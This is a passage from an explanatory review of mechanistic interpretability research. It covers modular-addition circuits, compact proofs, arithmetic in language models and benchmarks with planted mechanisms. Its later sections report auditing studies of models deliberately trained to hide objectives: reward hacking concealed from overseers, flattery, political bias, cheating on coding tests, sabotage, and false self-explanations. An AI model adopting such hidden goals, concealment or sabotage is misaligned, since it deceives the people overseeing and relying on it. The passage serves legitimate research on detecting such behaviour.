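The score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied avoids this by adding up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A wrong answer may be close to the right one on one circle but not on all five.

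Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Of the 512 units in its main layer, 433 closely followed formulas made from the cosines and sines of a single circle. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the values from the formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five circles from the output made the network much worse, and keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%.

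This is unusually strong evidence, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the account describes what the layer of ordinary units produces without explaining how.

### Averaging points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with 59 numbers and concluded that some of them used another method. In an ordinary transformer, attention multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on other positions, so it can help with the multiplications above. They also trained a version in which every position always got the same weight. That version still placed the numbers on circles and got the answers right, but its behaviour did not fit the addition of angles.

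They proposed that the network averages the two points. The average of two points on a circle usually lies inside it, like a topping on a pizza, so they called this method the *pizza* and the earlier one the *clock*.

For 9 + 5, the points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). Their average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway between their angles. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is again 2. The doubling is needed because pairs with the same answer can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. For example, the average for 1 + 1 lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the pizza. A network can approximate the doubling by comparing absolute values, which ordinary units can compute, so it needs no multiplication.

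The method fails for 9 + 3 because the two points, (0, −1) and (0, 1), are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The same happens with 10 + 4. The right answers are 12 and 2, but a pizza network with one circle gets the same average for both sums, so it can't distinguish them.

A standard identity shows how the signal fades as the numbers move apart:

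cos x + cos y = 2 × cos((x − y)/2) × cos((x + y)/2)

The sum of the sines has the same form, with sin((x + y)/2) at the end. The average of the two points therefore lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, and the scores for a candidate c are

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the last factor is 1 in both formulas.

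| Sum | Difference between the numbers | Clock score of the right answer | Pizza score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 + 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

### What separated the two kinds of network

These formulas make different predictions even for networks that answer every question correctly. Zhong and colleagues tested them on two such networks, one with ordinary attention (thought to use the clock algorithm) and one with constant attention (thought to use the pizza algorithm).

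Researchers first tested whether the score of the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers being added. They divided how much the score varied among pairs with the same difference by how much it varied among all pairs. The ratio would be 0 if only the difference mattered. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

The researchers next measured how the scores responded to small changes in each input point. If a network averages the points, moving either one has the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of moving one depends on where the other is. Similarly, in 2 × 5, adding 1 to the 2 raises the result by 5, but adding 1 to the 5 raises it by 2. The responses to the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

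The most direct test was to remove all but one circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain differences between the two inputs, as the formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network has trouble when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. No two lie exactly opposite, because 59 is odd. Using several circles mostly makes up for this problem. With three, the pizza network was right 91.4% of the time and the clock network was always right.

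With only one circle left in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in all the network's scores, while the clock formula explained 75%. If nobody had thought of the pizza formula, researchers might have taken 75% as a decent result with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the measurements switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and in wider networks the switch happened closer to ordinary attention. But only 34% of all their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper doesn't explain.

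### Were they the same algorithm?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares both to the *Chinese remainder theorem*, which recovers a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which rules out all of these except 2.

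A prime number like 59 can't be split up this way. In the proposed account, each unit instead picks out answers that lie close together on its own circle. Units with different circles pick out different sets of answers, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number at which addition wraps around, and the trained networks matched this prediction.

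They also found that nearly every unit in the first layer receives the sum of two waves, one that depends on a and one that depends on b. This was also true in the supposed clock networks, whose units the earlier account had described with products of waves.

At this stage, McCracken and colleagues still allowed that clocks and pizzas might be different ways to carry out one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further, arguing that the clock does not arise naturally at all. The team downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the input to the first layer of units. A clock should produce a circle there, because the angles have already been added. Both networks produced a filled disc, as the pizza account predicts. The team then trained hundreds more networks and found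 discs in most of those with either kind of attention.

I would not call this a complete refutation of the clock, partly because the measurements in the same paper still separate networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. The two groups differed in how symmetrically they responded to their two inputs, by 0.78 on a statistical scale where 0 means no difference. The paper's table labels this difference very strong. The paper's explanation is that both kinds of network lie on one continuum, and that ordinary attention lets some units move away from pure averaging. A few units in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the angles.

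The claim that attention finishes adding the angles looks wrong for the networks examined, but Zhong and colleagues did measure a real difference of degree.

Most of the evidence from 2023 also fits the revised account, because both accounts include the circles, the use of several circles at once and the form of the scores. They differ on the step in the middle. Researchers have been slow to adopt the revision. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that networks learn.

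*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes another case in which two computations looked different only because of how researchers arranged the numbers. Networks trained on multiplication that wraps around had seemed to use every possible frequency, with no simple pattern. Nguyen wrote each number as a power of the same base and reordered the numbers by exponent, and a few clear frequencies appeared. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. If numbers wrap around at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

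### Combining rearrangements

Hours on a clock form what mathematicians call a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another. A network trained on this second group receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock account to all such groups in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They proposed that the network stores each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the matrices for the two inputs. To score a candidate answer, it in effect undoes the candidate and checks how close the result is to no change. For the most important kind of matrix in their network, this amounts to counting how many of the five objects are back where they started, and only the right candidate returns all five. On a clock, the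 matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to adding angles.

Two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. But the account did not explain how the units multiply matrices.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each unit is tied to a *coset*, a set of rearrangements such as the 24 that move the first object to third place. The unit's two inputs cancel out when the combined rearrangement belongs to that set. Otherwise, the unit raises the scores of the rearrangements outside the set. The network then finds the answer by elimination.

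Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found gaps in both accounts. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) The coset account describes when a unit's inputs cancel, but many choices of weights would satisfy that condition, including some that would make the network perform badly. For example, a unit would be of little use if its inputs also nearly cancelled for many rearrangements outside the set.

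Their own account starts from a small set of points that every rearrangement of the objects shuffles among themselves. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The network has at least one unit for every ordered pair of points, so at least 25 in this case. When the units' contributions are summed, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

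Both earlier teams had made correct observations. A unit's input weights fit the new description exactly when they have both the property Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one Stander and colleagues noticed. The new account also explains how the units work together, and why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results used one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest set of points has five members for the more common kind and ten for the other, so the network needs 25 units for the first and 100 for the second.

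Interventions had not settled which account was right. Stander and colleagues ran several, with results compatible with their coset account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account could not be right, the results were still compatible with it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding the network. Someone who does understand it should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation. For example, if an explanation shows that the order of the inputs is irrelevant, one order can stand in for all of them.

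A *compact proof* comes from a program that receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy. The program must never return a number above the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. In Wu and colleagues' version, it works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. Work out how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
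3. Work out the most by which the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the lead is 5 and the errors can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right on that input. If the errors could reduce it by 6, the proof can't count the input as correct, although the network may still answer it correctly.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small networks that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. According to their explanation, the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies.

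| What the proof uses | Proven accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation, all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| the network's separate paths, and the irrelevance of order | 95.31% | 34 million |
| more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof gives up less than five percentage points and takes about four million times less computation. The third loses much more, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Small errors in different parts of a network may cancel in practice, but a proof can't include this effect without an explanation of why they cancel. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of such errors a central obstacle.

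Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the group of rearrangements. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and proved an accuracy of 100%. Checking with their own explanation took 0.75 seconds and proved an accuracy of at least 50.4% on average. The bound was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest. The bound from the coset account was 0% for all 100.

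Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found 45 networks that did not fit their explanation. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points. The average bound for the other 55 networks was 91.7%. The proofs had therefore revealed networks that the researchers did not understand, although these networks all had the properties that the two earlier teams described.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% is weaker evidence against one, because whoever translates the explanation into a proof may do it badly. In the experiments on finding the largest of four numbers, leaving out one technique for estimating errors cut a bound from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the explanation was the same and the proof took about as much computation. Wu and colleagues accept that their proof for the coset account may have made some unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. They worked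 from a description by the researchers who proposed the account, but chose the proof themselves.

Compact proofs can also measure how simple an explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as rewarding accuracy with a tighter bound and simplicity with a shorter proof. Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements. The method has since helped fill the gap in the clock account. *Modular addition without black-boxes* treats the layer of units as approximating an area by adding up many thin slices, and Wu and colleagues report that this insight allows error bounds to be computed in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

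### Addition in large language models

A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text, and nobody can check all its inputs. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two opposing views of how such models add, either by an algorithm or by a "bag of heuristics".

The heuristics account comes from Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024). They traced arithmetic to a small share of a model's units, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes answers that fit the pattern more likely. For 36 + 59, one unit might boost answers between 90 and 100, and another might boost answers that end in 5. Both units make 95 more likely, although no single unit computes the sum.

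Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models store numbers on a *helix*, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height on the helix represents its size, and its position around the helix repeats at regular intervals, such as every 10 or every 100. According to the summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and interventions showed that the helix affects the model's answers.

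The same sum shows how this could work. On a circle that repeats every 100, each increase of 1 is a turn of 3.6°, so 36 and 59 are at 129.6° and 212.4°. These angles add up to 342°, which corresponds to 95, but a small error in the angle could change the answer to 93 or 97. On a circle that repeats every 10, the angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. The first circle gives the approximate size of the answer, and the second gives its last digit.

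The two accounts need not conflict when they describe individual units. A unit that follows the fast circle and is active only near its peak will look like a rule for answers ending in 5. One that follows the slow circle will look like a rule for answers in a certain range. McCracken and colleagues found the same correspondence in small networks, where a unit driven by a wave is active on a set of neighbouring answers. Anthropic's trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku found one path for the rough size of the answer and another for its last digit, which also fits either account.

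The two accounts do conflict if the heuristics account means that the model has no general method. A model that relies on separate rules should fail on some sums because no rule covers them, whereas a general method with some noise should produce answers that are slightly off. *Close enough?* describes work that points towards a noisy general method for long additions. In a model proposed by Wen and colleagues, noise sometimes pushes the signal for a carry over the boundary between two digits, so the errors tend to be off by one. This doesn't rule out separate rules for short sums, which a model has seen many times in training.

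Different language models may also add in different ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that how numbers were split into tokens determined whether the models learned circles. If an answer takes several tokens of three digits each, the model has to compute sums that wrap around at 1,000, and it learns circles. If the answer fits in one token, several methods work, and which one the model learns depends on the details of training.

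Language models do not always use the clock, even for questions about cycles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days and months. To find the month five months after September, the model adds 9 and 5 in base ten to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of going directly around a circle of 12. The researchers traced the addition to 28 units that the model uses for all three kinds of question.

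## How well do the tests work when the true mechanism is known?

Researchers have no independent record of how Llama-3.1-8B adds months, so they can't say how much of the 28-unit account is correct. If an account passes a test, it may be right, or the test may be too easy. To find out which, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can then measure how much of the mechanism a method finds and how much it reports that isn't there.

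Researchers can get a network whose mechanism is known by writing the mechanism directly into the weights, by training a network to follow a chosen circuit, or by training a hidden behaviour into a language model and asking someone else to find it.

### Writing a program into the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs use two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does. The other averages values from several positions, as an attention head does.

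One of their programs computes what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it works like this:

1. Write 1 for every x and 0 for every other letter, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. At each position, average the values up to that point, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler determines which values each step can take, builds a layer of units for step 1 and an attention head for step 2, and puts them in the right order. It also reserves a separate place in the residual stream for each result. The finished network has 14 numbers per token: 12 encode the input and two hold the results. A correct explanation must include the units that mark each x and the head that averages the marks.

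Lindner and colleagues left it to others to evaluate interpretability methods. Their networks also differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide known circuits in more realistic networks. They trained one network to follow each of 85 compiled programs, and another to follow a simplified version of the circuit for choosing between two names. During training, they made the same activation swap in both the circuit and the network, and penalised the network when the outputs differed.

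An earlier version of this training allowed components outside the circuit to affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and in the circuit component A does the whole computation. Two components outside the circuit, B and C, output x and −x. These cancel, so the network's answers are right and every swap of A has the predicted effect. But swapping B alone changes the output, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping components outside the circuit and penalising any change in the output. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data.

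They then graded five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. Each method ranks the connections between components, and its score is the probability that it ranks a random true connection above a random false one. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored significantly higher than three of the others. It did not differ significantly from the fourth, *EAP with integrated gradients*, which uses gradients to estimate an intervention's effect. Earlier researchers had compared ACDC with one of those three methods on circuits that people had found by hand, and saw no clear difference. On the known circuits, a random score for ACDC was higher than a random score for that method about 74% of the time.

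Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits they treat as ground truth may not be entirely correct. When they set components outside those circuits to zero, some of the outputs changed. Zero ablation is known to be unreliable, though, and that alone may explain the changes.

### A ranking of methods

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on one network with a planted circuit and four ordinary language models. Nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary models, so for those it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and computes the average gap between the circuit and the model, where 0 is perfect.

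| Method | Planted circuit: true connections ranked above false ones | Gap, GPT-2 (names) | Gap, Qwen-2.5 (names) | Gap, Llama-3.1 (easy science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP, a quick estimate from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
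| EAP with integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Mueller and colleagues rank the "inputs" version of EAP with integrated gradients first overall, but on the planted circuit it only tied with information flow routes, a method whose circuits reproduce the ordinary models badly. Patching every connection found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Faithfulness, which most circuit researchers measure, was therefore a poor guide to which method found the right connections in the one case where the right connections were known. One planted circuit is little evidence, and the researchers ran the slow patching method on fewer examples.

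The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis was that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. In Gemma-2, distributed alignment search located the position with an average interchange accuracy of 77%, compared with 63% for a search over ordinary units and 51% for the same search over sparse autoencoder features. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it builds its directions to fit the hypothesis. The other two methods differed only in what they searched, and across the tasks the autoencoder features were no better than ordinary units.

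No method convincingly found a carried 1 in two-digit addition. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and the best for Llama-3.1 was 65%. The models may store the carry in a form these methods can't detect, or they may not carry at all. Anthropic's trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that Haiku doesn't.

### Testing the claims made for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked a set of statistical tests on compiled networks, then applied the tests to circuits that people had discovered in trained models. The two compiled circuits reverse a sequence and compute the share of x's. Two of the discovered circuits, both in GPT-2 small, choose between two names and complete a date range with a later year ("greater-than"). The other two, in very small transformers, continue a repeated sequence (induction) and fill in variable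 names in a program's documentation (docstring).

Three of the tests are strict. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data contradict this.

- *Equivalence* asks whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to score higher on a random input, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
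- *Independence* asks whether the rest of the network still carries information about the task once the circuit is gone. The null hypothesis is that its scores are statistically independent of the whole model's scores.
- *Minimality* asks whether the circuit has unnecessary connections. To learn what an unnecessary connection looks like, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing a connection from them. The null hypothesis is that removing a given connection of the real circuit has a larger effect than this more than 90% of the time. The circuit fails if they can reject this for any of its connections, after correcting for the number tested.

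| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reversal | passes | passes | passes |
| Compiled: share of x's | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction | fails | passes | passes |
| Docstring | fails | fails | passes |
| Two names | fails | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | fails | fails | fails |

The compiled circuits passed every test, as they should, and no discovered circuit passed them all. The equivalence test is oddly harsh, though, because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half of the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit can also pass a strict test simply because there are too few data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits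 pass their equivalence and independence tests.

In the two more flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special, so the circuit needs positive evidence to pass.

- *Sufficiency* asks whether the circuit is more faithful than random circuits. The null hypothesis is that it beats fewer than 90% of them. With the 100 random circuits used here, it has to beat at least 96 to pass at the usual 5% level.
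- *Partial necessity* asks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. The null hypothesis is that this happens at most 90% of the time.

The discovered circuits did much better on these. The names and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the network. The docstring circuit no longer passed this test when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model.

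In the necessity tests for the names and greater-than tasks, replacing the activations in the whole model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit, so damage alone is a poor measure of whether a circuit is right. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the names circuit, without making either much less faithful.

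### Hiding a behaviour in a language model

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. A game with four human teams can't show which tools are useful, and the players can't repeat it once they know the answer.

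In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. Every model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

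With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a tool that used another model to write many openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and returned the results. It raised success to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly on models trained on documents, and only with the milder training against confession, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

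Some of these failures were the agent's fault. One target cheated at programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles, where a more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, which made the test easier.

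### Does looking inside add anything?

An investigator with an interpretability tool may succeed only because the model would have revealed its behaviour anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Pando* to separate the tool's contribution from what the model would reveal without it. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each using between one and four of the ten fields in an input. For example, one model might answer whether to act without permission based on the level of oversight, whether anyone was keeping logs, and the estimated risk.

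A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation. An investigator saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool. A language model used this to guess the rule, and another applied the guess to predict the answers for new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions matched the hidden-rule model's answers.

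| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over decision trees (no tool) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

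When the models' explanations of their own behavior were true, reading them worked best. Otherwise, RelP, a method derived from gradient heatmaps, worked best. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

RelP's advantage looks smaller beside the last row, which comes from a simple program that took a majority vote among decision trees consistent with the ten answers. When the explanations were false, the program predicted almost as well as RelP without using the model's internals. But it was designed for rules that were decision trees, and a real auditor would not know that in advance. RelP was also clearly better at identifying which fields mattered. When no explanation was given, it scored 78.4% on a measure of this, against 68.0% for the program and 61.6% for the ten answers alone. Exact thresholds are hard to recover from ten examples even when the investigator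 has the right fields.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a field was in the rule. The share was 55.5% for RelP, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoders and for a method that reads the model's provisional predictions from its middle layers. That last method's scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

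### Are planted mechanisms too tidy?

Success on a planted mechanism may not carry over to a learned one. A compiled network stores each result separately, while a trained network may spread one quantity over many units and use each unit for several quantities. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a related worry about their own models, citing evidence that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, easily readable part of a network. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network.

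Gupta and colleagues reply that a planted circuit is still useful for ruling methods out. They argue that if a method can't find the circuit in a tiny network that does one task, it won't give faithful results on a frontier model. Zhong and colleagues defend *Pando* in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues also checked how realistic their networks were, and found that the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. ACDC's results on their networks were also closer to its results on ordinary networks than its results on compiled networks were.

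But the argument from failure works only if planted mechanisms are easier in every way that matters to the method, and sometimes they aren't. The special training in *InterpBench* left very small gradients, which may be why some gradient methods did badly there. *Pando* and *AuditBench* used ready-made sparse autoencoders trained before the behaviour was planted, so their dictionaries may not have contained a feature for it. *Pando* therefore shows that these autoencoders didn't help, which matters to someone who has to audit a model now, but it is weaker evidence about what an autoencoder trained on the altered model would find.

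This excuse doesn't apply to the poor results Korznikov and colleagues got with artificial activations, because they trained the autoencoders on data that contained the known features.

### Is mechanistic work worth the effort?

The most influential criticism came from researchers who had built some of these tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that a method on its way to explaining models should already do something useful that simpler methods could not.

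The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different prompts, which included new tricks for disguising a harmful request and new harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as finding synonyms for its words. They expected autoencoder features to help, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn spurious cues. Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

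The autoencoders did reveal formatting differences that the team had missed between the harmful and harmless training prompts, which came from different collections. A probe could have used these differences, such as a tendency to end in brackets, as a shortcut. The team removed them before the comparison, so the probe also benefited from this discovery. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple baselines when they looked for spurious correlations.

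By December 2025 the team, led by Nanda, had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the change and recommends trying prompting, probes and written reasoning before inventing more complicated methods. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited work at Anthropic on a model's awareness of being tested, where adding a direction to the activations had beaten complex methods. He still sees value in looking inside models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes as a "really boring technique" that works, and said he wanted interpretability to help decide whether worrying behaviour in real models is a cause for concern.

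Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point out that a probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what someone has thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and can suggest a hypothesis. In *AuditBench*, on one version of a model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Smith and colleagues accept that autoencoders are worth keeping for exploring mysterious failures. Mueller and colleagues see real progress in the field, since the best methods for finding circuits are far better than random ones.

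The critics have the better case on sparse autoencoders if the standard is whether an explanation predicted something that simpler methods missed. In the regulation example, two tools that only varied the prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Another hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped to find it, but having the model write the *user's* messages did, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

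The critics' case doesn't extend to everything inside a network. RelP identified which fields a model used when the model's own explanation was missing or false, and it did better than a program that had been given the kind of rule to look for. Full mechanistic accounts have also yielded predictions that would be hard to get another way, but in much smaller networks. The pizza formula predicted which sums a network would get wrong with only one circle left, and nobody would have guessed those sums from the full network's nearly perfect answers. No comparable account of a large model has yet passed such a test against simple baselines.

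These benchmarks can't show whether unlabelled methods will find problems nobody has imagined, because a researcher had to think of every behaviour in them before planting it.
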